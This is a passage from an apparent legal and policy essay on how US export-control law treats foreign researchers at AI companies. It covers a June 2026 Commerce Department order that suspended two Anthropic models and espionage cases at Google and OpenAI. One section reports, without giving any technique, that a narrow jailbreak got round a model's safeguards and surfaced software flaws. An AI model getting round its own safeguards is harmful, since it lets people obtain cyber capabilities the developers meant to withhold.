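Their best reason is that a model can combine scattered public facts, or go beyond them, to produce an unpublished design. Roth's case gives this some support, since he was not excused for sharing the project's own data even though the physics behind his actuators was public. The comparison is imperfect, because Roth's reports came from the development of a real military system. A court might be less willing to treat a model's rearrangement of published material as technical data, especially if any competent engineer would have arranged it the same way.

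They also note that under ITAR, information enters the public domain only by certain routes, such as bookshops, public libraries and ordinarily published university research, while under the EAR a public website is enough. A model could therefore repeat something from a website that Commerce would regard as published but the State Department might not. That would be odd, because the French engineer could presumably read the same website at his desk without his employer exporting anything.

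Finally, they argue that an answer to one user is not a publication, even if anybody can use the model. This is true but adds little, because public information stays public when a model repeats it to one user, and the company has to rely on some other exclusion for information that isn't public anyway.

The rule on public information probably protects a company from most of what its models write, but it doesn't protect the company when an answer is specific, correct and new, which is the kind of answer a weapons test is designed to find. ITAR could also apply to less original answers. Helping a foreign person to design a defence article can be a "defence service", and a model that corrects someone's missile design is doing something very similar.

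Classifying a model's answers one by one is not practical. A model writes an answer in seconds, but an expert can take hours to decide whether a piece of information is controlled, according to Khawam and Schnabel, and the result also depends on the recipient's nationality and location. Refusing every question near a controlled subject would make models much less useful, because the two control lists cover large parts of aerospace, computing and advanced manufacturing. When Khawam and Schnabel wrote, neither department had given developers authoritative guidance.

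For internal use, they recommend technology control plans like those at universities and defence companies. The company would log all use of internal models, screen and train its staff, secure its buildings and networks, and audit the results. They expect this to reduce the risk substantially without excluding foreign staff. That may be optimistic for weapons tests. A log would record the engineer's question and the answer, but someone qualified would have to read it, and by then the export would have happened. The safest course would be to assign those tests to US persons, but the company would then lose its foreign specialists on some of its most important safety work.

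### Using a model over the internet

In January 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau held that letting people abroad use software on an American server was not an export if they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown also lists a 2011 opinion and reports that all three were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

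Under these opinions, a foreign customer who sends questions to a closed model does not receive an export of the model, because the weights and code stay where they are. But the bureau never excused the transfer of controlled technology, so a company could not use the opinions to defend sending an answer that contained a controlled design.

The opinions are also of limited use to a foreign researcher inside an AI company. A researcher who only queries a finished model is in much the same position as a customer, but one who trains the model reads its code, sees its unpublished results and may handle the weights, and each of these can be a release.

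Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic departed from its earlier view by applying the licence requirement to remote access as well. The November 2026 rule is narrower. It requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parents are in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or 2,500 chips that each score 4,800.

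Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the old opinions considerably but does not entirely overturn them. The rule restricts remote computing by controlling the chips, and its application depends on where the customer's company is based. It does not concern users such as a Chinese citizen working for an American AI company in California.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would go further. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the bill would let the government extend existing export controls to remote access to an item if the government found that such use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Representative Lawler brought the bill to the House floor on January 12, 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and the House passed it that day. It then went to the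 Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. On July 30, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress.

Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks the Commerce Department lacks this power now. The bill is some evidence of that, but not very strong. Legislators also write bills to settle an argument or to confirm a power an agency already claims, and one chamber's vote in 2026 can't establish what the 2018 Act meant.

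The sponsors' main concern is Chinese companies renting American chips, but the House bill's wording is much broader. A Congressional Research Service summary, reproduced on the website Congress Docket, defines remote access as access by a foreign person, through a network, from a different location than the item. Read literally, this includes a Canadian researcher in San Francisco who uses a model on her employer's servers in Texas. She would need a licence only if officials had placed the model under export controls and made the finding of serious risk, but under the old opinions her access might not have been an export.

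The Senate version seems less likely to affect her. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly even for its purpose of controlling rented computing power. Senators could broaden that definition, and it might then cover the use of models as well as chips.

### Skill in people's heads

A control list cannot describe what a researcher has learned from five years of training models, so the rules can apply only when she passes on something specific. She passes on nothing when she uses that experience to notice sooner than others that a training run is going wrong.

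The foreign researcher may also be the source of the know-how. Suppose a Chinese employee of an American company thinks of a better way to train a model. His employer has not released the idea to him, because he had it first, and when he explains it to an American colleague there is no foreign recipient. But if the colleague then improves the method and the method is controlled, the company may need a licence before the colleague can explain the improvement to him.

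If he later describes the improved method to a new employer in China, he may well break the law, but anyone else would be unlikely to notice. Even if a rival's model improved, its own researchers might have had the same idea or read about a similar one. The Corson panel worried most about this kind of know-how, which also leaves the least evidence.

### What it would take to use the Arms Export Control Act

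Everything above assumes that ordinary AI models stay under the Commerce Department. But a model built specially for a weapon, such as one that steers a particular missile, needs no new entry because ITAR already covers it.

To bring general-purpose AI under the AECA, the State Department would have to find that it gave a critical military or intelligence advantage and add it to the US Munitions List. A company could not get its model removed merely by showing that most customers used it for civilian tasks such as writing emails. Cryptography is a loose precedent, since the government kept it on the list while its civilian uses grew.

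The AECA bars courts from reviewing the choice itself. Like Roth, an AI company could dispute whether its model met the description, such as a computing threshold, but it could not ask a judge to rule that general-purpose models are not weapons. The company could separately bring a constitutional challenge, which would probably be stronger if the government tried to stop it from publishing its research.

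The change would severely affect foreign staff. The company would have to consider their past citizenships and would lose the fundamental research exclusion, and the controls would cover compiled programs as well as source code. If the government listed a whole model, even unpublished instructions for using it could be technical data, so an engineer might need a licence to show a foreign colleague how to run it.

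Officials could avoid some of this by listing only the weights, or only models with particular military abilities. But they would again have to describe an ability precisely enough for a company to test for it, and a foreign researcher who ran the test might be the first person to receive the controlled information.

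## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department put two Anthropic models under export control by writing to the company, without adding a new list entry or using the AECA. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. The controls lasted 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes them as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. They are also the closest thing so far to a trial of a nationality rule at an AI company.

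### The earlier proposal to bar foreign staff

While discussing the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on June 2, some administration officials had already suggested restricting foreign employees' access to frontier models at American AI companies. The technology news site The Information reported this on June 16, according to 董's article *Fable5下架”引发AI监管“武器化”猜测* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* adds that industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order. It isn't clear whether the proposal would have covered every nationality or only some.

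The order Trump signed was voluntary for developers, who could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Officials could help choose "trusted partners" for early access. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the order explicitly avoided a licensing system.

The companies do not seem to have considered the question of foreign staff settled. The Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reports that in the days before the letter to Anthropic, the industry was still trying to ensure that foreign researchers could keep developing the most advanced models. After the letter, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told his staff that the company had argued strongly to the government that building AI takes talent from all over the world. The five university presidents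 had sent three cabinet secretaries a joint letter in 1981, but OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, warned employees not to coordinate a response with Anthropic or other laboratories, because antitrust rules applied.

Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS said the government was especially concerned about Chinese citizens working on frontier models. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had told a court that Anthropic employed many foreign nationals to build its models, and that any who were subject to another country's intelligence law increased the risk from adversaries. His statement was part of the Pentagon's defense against a lawsuit in which Anthropic challenged the decision to call it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon made that decision after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic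 surveillance.

### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The German broadcaster DW reported that anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 was mostly for vetted organisations. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards against uses such as finding software vulnerabilities.

On June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security can use such letters to require one company to get a licence for a named export without publishing a rule. Lutnick required a licence for any export of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered deemed exports. PYMNTS's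 *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* notes that Lutnick also threatened criminal penalties.

Green card holders and refugees are not foreign persons, so some of Anthropic's non-citizen employees could have lawfully kept using the models under the order. News reports often described it, incorrectly, as limiting the models to US citizens.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The order allowed it to keep serving Americans, but the company could not tell which users were American, because an email address and a payment card don't reveal citizenship or immigration status. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

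Even a reliable check at login would have missed some foreign users. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that many customers reach a model through an API, from inside their own sales tools, coding software or automated agents. A foreign employee of an American customer might use Fable 5 that way without having an account or knowing which model had answered. To comply, each customer would have had to find every program that could call the model and check the status of everyone who used those programs.

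The shutdown also affected people officials presumably did not want to exclude. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told the Financial Times (reprinted in The Irish Times, 2026) that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because it stopped allied governments from using the models for cyber defence just when they needed to.

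### Why the government acted

Lutnick justified the order by saying that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. He did not explain in his letter why this had become urgent three days after the release, and Anthropic and the administration have given different accounts of the reason.

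Anthropic said the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It said a demonstration of the technique had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. It called the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it worked only in specific circumstances and did not unlock the model's cyber abilities in general. Anthropic thought no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over narrow ones would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to every developer.

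Anthropic later confirmed that the technique came from researchers at Amazon, according to MLex's summary of its statement, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Officials took it much more seriously. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes a series of tense calls on the Friday between administration officials and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to the Executive Brief's summary of their report, *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and officials felt they had "proof". They urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

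Other officials were blunter. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Michael said in October that the company had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

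The two accounts disagree more about how bad the flaw was than about the calls. Asking for more time can look like a refusal to someone who wants the model offline that evening. Without the Amazon report or the NSA's assessment, outsiders can't judge whether the urgency was reasonable. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a further motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. That would make the worry about foreign intelligence more concrete, but the claim rests on one unnamed source.

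A jailbreak works equally well for Americans and foreigners, so restricting access by nationality was an odd remedy. Joe Khawam, the former State Department lawyer cited above, thought officials actually wanted Anthropic to take the model down and had to cut off all foreigners to achieve that. 董 reports that he called the legal step a considerable leap. If he is right about their aim, Anthropic's foreign employees lost access mainly because officials could use export law to stop a release quickly. Still, the earlier staff proposal suggests that some in the administration would not have minded this effect.

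### How the controls ended

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. It removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as saying that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that the company had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. Anthropic said the approved customers were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

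The letter did not exempt anyone from the controls on Fable 5. So for four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could use the model with fewer safeguards but still needed a licence for Fable 5, which had been on sale to the public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

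| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Open to the public | Mostly for vetted organisations |
| June 12 | Licence needed for every foreign person; off for all customers | Licence needed for every foreign person; off for all customers |
| June 26 | No change | Listed US organisations may use it; their foreign staff and Anthropic's are exempt |
| June 30 | Controls lifted; gradual return from July 1 | Controls lifted; US organisations first, with other partners to follow |

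The June 26 exemption covered whole workforces because of who employed them. In the ordinary deemed export process, an employer normally applies for one named person, and officials look at that person's citizenship and CV. The published accounts of the letter mention no separate treatment for Chinese nationals, the group that had worried officials most. The 2022 chip controls had spared foreign employees in much the same way.

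### Inside Anthropic

No published account explains how Anthropic organised its work while its foreign employees could not use the models. The company announced the shutdown for customers but did not say whether its American staff kept access. If they did, colleagues on the same team would have been working with different models, and someone would have had to decide what an American engineer could show a Canadian one. If Anthropic also switched the models off internally, it avoided that problem, but none of its employees could use them.

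The letter, as quoted in the press, controlled "the Mythos or Fable models". It did not mention training methods, unpublished results or the next model in development. A foreign researcher could probably have continued most of that work, although a cautious lawyer might have worried about code or data closely tied to the two models. The Financial Times read the directive more broadly, as a ban on foreign researchers developing the most advanced models.

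If a similar rule applied to every laboratory, companies could apply for licences or reassign people, so Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* went too far in suggesting that frontier models might become illegal to develop because so many foreigners work on them. But laboratories would be much slower if they had to wait for a licence each time they wanted a foreign engineer to work on a new model, and Anthropic's 18 days give little idea of how much slower.

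### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence" user, or be put to such a use, in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.

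The EAR provision concerns particular countries, but the order applied to Canadians as much as to Russians. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also objects that the letter never said which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for seeing a risk, but found no precedent for extending the provision to every foreign person. The government could answer that a ban limited to China would be easy to evade, because anyone can open an account in a friendly country and pass on what they learn. This is a fair point about customers, whom Anthropic knew only by their accounts, but it is less persuasive about employees, whose identities the company knows.

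The objection to the second ground is procedural. On June 18 four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they read section 4817 as requiring before officials identify an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other companies' models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested those models against the same standard.

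Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered part of this at a House hearing in July. He confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He said is-informed letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications involve. That may well be correct for the EAR provision, but it doesn't settle the question about section 4817, because the members were asking what the statute requires rather than what the bureau usually does.

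Both grounds also apply only if there was an export. The Harvard essay argues that someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code, so Anthropic has not released the model to them. The bureau said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, and its older opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion.

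Commerce might reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares the model to a compiled program, which the deemed export rule doesn't cover even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because distillation may be a much more practical way to copy a model than reverse engineering is to copy a large program.

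The essay makes an exception for Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, because giving them the weights probably is a release. The order's legal basis was therefore stronger for these employees than for the public. A court that accepted the argument about access might strike down the controls on customers and leave them in place only for foreign engineers who handle the weights. Those engineers would then have to rely on the other objections, such as the mismatch between a rule that covers certain countries and an order that bars all foreign nationals.

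The essay also mentions that Anthropic might rely on the EAR's exclusion for published software. This seems less promising because the exclusion covers what the owner has actually made available, and although hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, none of them could download it.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic complied with the order and did not sue over it, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, filed a complaint in the federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It told the court that the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported.

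Legion asked the judge to set the directive aside and sought a preliminary injunction to block it in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company said the government had gone beyond what the 2018 Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, allow. According to the Harvard essay, Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which the emergency powers law exempts from control.

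No court seems to have ruled on any of this. The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, so a judge may consider the case moot. Legion's Canadians used the model from abroad and never handled its weights, so a ruling for Legion might have rested on remote access. Such a ruling might not have helped foreign researchers in the United States much.

### What officials have said since

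At the July hearing, Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks and says the threat of immediate export controls backs the framework.

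The threat may already have had some effect. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced that it had shown the government its new models and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of trusted partners. The company called this a short-term step. Mayer Brown's account doesn't suggest that the company had received a letter.

Michael repeated the threat in October, when he was a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force. When The Information asked him in an interview whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of a technology. Encryption is a somewhat discouraging precedent. In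 *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus noted that past attempts to restrict software exports had generally failed, though he also thought Anthropic had invited the June order by advertising how dangerous its model was.

The government has apparently not issued a general rule on foreign nationals' access to AI models since June, and the November rule on chips does not concern AI companies' employees. Laboratories have the two June letters as guidance on whether their foreign researchers may work on their next models, but both letters applied only to Anthropic.

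### How far the June order tested a nationality rule

The shutdown showed that a developer with hundreds of millions of users could not sort them by immigration status in an evening. It is much weaker evidence that a company could not apply a similar rule to its staff. An AI company has personnel files and often visa forms for its foreign employees, so it could probably have produced a fairly good list of foreign persons within a day or two. Keeping restricted information from those employees in meetings, shared code and chat messages would have been harder.

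The order also came after Anthropic's foreign researchers had helped build the two models and learned how they worked. Taking away their access could stop them from running the models or copying the files, but they would still know the training methods. A rule that began before training would restrict much more, and a company would have to apply it while the code and results changed daily.

The episode did not test the licensing system either. Lutnick's letter told Anthropic to apply for licences, but the controls ended through negotiation between the company's leaders and cabinet officials. Nothing published indicates that the bureau granted any employee a licence. The controls lasted 18 days, less than a third of the average 62 days it took to process an application in 2025. Most researchers can work on something else for two or three weeks, especially if they expect the controls to end.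 They might find it harder to wait a year for a licence while their American colleagues move on to the next model.

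## What a bar on foreign researchers would cost and what it would stop

The June 2026 controls ended too soon to show how much a lasting bar on foreign researchers would hurt an AI company. Better evidence of the harm comes from counts of who does AI research in the United States and from the experience of some Chinese graduate students whom the government began refusing visas in 2020. The evidence of benefit consists of a few criminal cases and many warnings from officials.

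The effects of a bar depend on its kind. An access rule, like the June order, lets a company employ foreign researchers but keeps certain models, code or methods from them. A hiring rule stops the company from employing them. A hiring rule has greater drawbacks, but an access rule does little to stop employees from taking material they weren't given access to.

### How many people a bar would affect

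Arguments about foreign AI researchers often start from a figure of about 70%. According to Just Security, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University found that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories at "up to 70 percent", which is hard to check because the companies don't publish such figures.

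Both numbers include people whom export law would not treat as foreign. Someone who came from India at the age of six and later became a citizen is foreign-born, and an American with an Oxford doctorate is foreign-educated, but a bar on foreign persons would affect neither. It would also exempt green card holders. If 70% of a laboratory's technical staff were foreign-born and half of those held green cards or US citizenship, the bar would still cover about 35% of the technical staff, a very large loss.

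The think tank MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker sorts researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by where they took their undergraduate degrees. A Chinese citizen who went to college in Boston therefore counts as American-educated. The tracker also provides little information about engineers who keep large training runs going and rarely publish.

Sources citing the tracker give figures that don't quite match. Hollingsworth, Xiong and Culver reported in a 2021 CNN article, *A Trump-era policy that shut out top Chinese students*, that about a third of top-tier AI researchers had taken their first degree in China, and that more than half of those had then studied, worked and lived in the United States. Just Security gives the China-educated share as 38%, up from 29% five years earlier, and says 72% of China-educated AI researchers are at American institutions. Graylin and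 Rosenwasser cite MacroPolo for a different claim, that more than two-thirds of the top-tier researchers working in the United States trained abroad. These figures may cover different years or different groups of researchers, so "more than half" and 72% don't establish a trend.

In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, estimated that a significant number of the company's employees were not US citizens and that some were Chinese nationals. She called foreign hires a "national strategic asset", according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). She also said that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American, and she wanted a faster route to citizenship for foreign staff. That would reduce the number of people a bar covers, but it would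 not change what the new citizens know or whom they talk to.

### What the 2020 visa ban did

In May 2020 President Trump signed a proclamation that kept out Chinese science and engineering graduate students with perceived links to the Chinese military. In practice, visa officers refused graduates of certain universities, including seven run by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees the defence industry. The Biden administration kept the policy.

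The State Department said in 2020 that it had barred at least 1,000 students, and in 2021 that the ban affected less than 2% of Chinese student visa applicants. Comparing the number barred with the roughly 370,000 Chinese students then in the country understates the ban's effect, because it applied to graduate students in technical fields, an estimated 16% of whom were Chinese nationals, and the count leaves out anyone who decided not to apply.

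Hollingsworth and colleagues interviewed several of these students. Dennis Hu was in the fourth year of a computer science doctorate at Northeastern University in Boston when he went home for the Lunar New Year in 2020. At first the pandemic stopped him from returning. By 2021 he had still not applied for a new visa, because his first degree was from one of the seven universities and he feared a refusal under the proclamation. He researched algorithm auditing, hoping to make Google's search results fairer. Kerry Fang had a full scholarship to study fusion energy at the University of California, Davis. A visa officer refused him in about ten minutes because of the college he had left seven years earlier.

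The visa test was based on where an applicant had studied, which gave officers very little information about what the applicant would work on. A bar on all foreign nationals would be even cruder, because it would apply regardless of military links.

Some students gave up on studying in the United States. A master's applicant whom CNN identified as Wan was hoping to go to Australia, and others were heading for Canada, Britain, Singapore or Hong Kong. The writer Eric Fish argued that the policy helped China bring its best people home. It probably did in some cases, but the destinations CNN listed were mostly outside mainland China. When the United States turns a researcher away, American laboratories lose that person, who does not necessarily go to a Chinese laboratory instead.

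These accounts don't measure how much research the country lost. Hu's friend Matthew Jagielski, who earned his doctorate at Northeastern, said that fewer graduate students means less research, but a university can often admit another student instead. The figures also don't measure how much espionage the ban prevented. The State Department called the policy narrowly targeted and necessary. CNN's article mentions Chinese students whom American prosecutors had charged with smuggling research or acting as illegal agents, but also botched prosecutions, including a case that prosecutors asked a judge to dismiss.

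### From students to laboratory staff

Laboratory staff may be less likely than these students to be driven away. An engineer with a high salary, company shares and children at an American school has more to lose by leaving than a student who hasn't arrived yet. Few other companies can offer as much computing power, so some engineers might put up with a lot of inconvenience to stay. But a laboratory would find it harder to replace someone who has trained several large models than a university would to fill a doctoral place.

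A bar on new hires might protect know-how in the long run, because a student who never gets a visa learns nothing in the United States that he can take elsewhere. The same bar could spread know-how if it covered existing staff. An engineer who loses access in her fifth year already knows how the company trains its models. She may have few reasons to stay if she can no longer do her job, and foreign employers will want her for what she knows.

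### How know-how leaves a company

An AI company can lose know-how by several routes, and a rule about its employees' nationality affects only some of them.

| Route | What usually leaves | Would a nationality rule block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by an employee | Files, recordings, passwords | Partly, if the thief is a foreign person and the rule covers what he takes |
| Intrusion from outside | Weights, code, internal messages | No, unless a foreign employee helps the intruder |
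| Staff moving to a rival or going home | Skill and remembered methods | For future hires, yes; for present staff it may make things worse |
| Publication | Methods, and sometimes weights | No |
| Distillation | A model's behaviour, through its answers | Not a rule about staff |

### Linwei Ding

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's summary of the indictment, he moved confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly affiliating himself with AI companies in China. The files totalled thousands of pages, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On January 29, 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

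Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the documents concerned AI chip technology and that Ding wanted to use them to build a start-up in China. The jury reached its verdict in only three hours. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Justice Department described the verdict as the first successful prosecution related to AI theft by China.

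Whether a nationality rule would have stopped Ding may depend on his immigration status. The Justice Department described him as a Chinese national living in Newark, California, which does not show whether he held a green card. If he did, the deemed export rule would not have applied to him. If he was on a visa, a strict access rule might have stopped him, because he took files that his job let him open.

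The government chose not to have such a rule for much of this technology when it left Chinese employees of American companies out of the October 2022 controls. Ding's conviction is some evidence against that choice, but it is a single case, and American chip and AI companies employ many Chinese engineers. Nobody knows how many thefts have gone undetected.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, an OpenAI security team found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room where executives discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who was an engineering lead at the company. The FBI did not specify his residence status (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). He had graduated from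 MIT in 2016 and spent five years at Meta, so he could have had time to get a green card.

Alfozan faces a charge of intercepting oral communications, with a maximum sentence of five years, and he is presumed innocent. Prosecutors have made several broader allegations:

- Investigators found dozens of recordings, many of meetings he had no authority to attend, and transcripts that he had sorted by date and content. Many of the discussions may contain trade secrets, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).
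- A member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting him by WhatsApp for a job on a planned AI project at home. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays a WIRED report, adds that the Saudi consulate offered to help fund his bail.
- A Saudi military official bought the plane tickets on which his wife and infant son left the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

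The defence disputes that Alfozan was a spy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defence's bail motion said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets, and nothing new to support speculation that he was an unregistered Saudi agent. Judge Alex Tse granted bail on November 24. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

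Prosecutors asked the court the next day to take him back into custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* lists a December 3 hearing. The FBI was also considering economic espionage charges, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties*. The two sides may disagree less about the evidence than they seem to, because a recording can contain a trade secret without showing that the person who made it meant to pass it on.

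An access rule would probably not have prevented what prosecutors allege. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. He is accused of recording conversations he was not supposed to hear, which required only access to the building and an empty room. A rule against hiring foreign persons might have kept him out, if he was a foreign person. OpenAI found the device in its own sweep, which did not require knowing who had planted it.

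In an earlier case, a 2019 indictment accused two Twitter employees of accessing information about users, including dissidents, and giving it to Saudi officials (the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* summarises the charges). Those user records are not controlled technology, so deemed export rules would not have stopped the employees from accessing them.

### Intrusion and staff who leave

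A hacker working from another country doesn't need a visa or a job at the company, so a bar on foreign researchers could help only where a foreign employee lets the hacker in, for instance by planting malicious software.

Closing one route may also push a foreign government towards another. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that China would stop using hackers to steal American intellectual property. John Demers, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, later said that the ironic result was Chinese intelligence services "developing and expanding the insider threat". His remark appears in CSIS's *Foreign Students and Technology Transfer*, an essay from around 2020. If he was right, a bar that made insiders harder to recruit would presumably shift some of that effort back to hacking.

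Staff who leave may take only their experience with them. According to the CSIS essay, Chinese students now return home much more often. In 2000, about 40,000 were studying abroad, and only a handful returned. For 2018, China's Ministry of Education counted 662,100 students abroad and 480,900 who returned, or about 73%.

That percentage covers every subject and every host country, so it is a poor guide to what a Chinese engineer at an American AI laboratory will do, especially as MacroPolo's figures suggest that a majority of the China-educated researchers it tracked ended up in the United States. A nationality rule also has no effect when an American engineer takes a company's methods to a domestic competitor or to a foreign company that pays better.

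### Publication and distillation

The export rules exempt published research, and anyone can read it. The CSIS essay illustrates this access with a spy trial in Boston, where its author was an expert witness for the defence. The defendant, an East German physicist out on bail, missed his daily call to a probation officer. The FBI agent was about to close Logan Airport and set up roadblocks when the physicist phoned to apologise. He had been in MIT's library, where his lawyer had him paged.

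Much of what a physicist wanted to know was in published work. Frontier AI companies publish less of their best work, but some release whole models, which a foreign researcher can download without working for an American employer.

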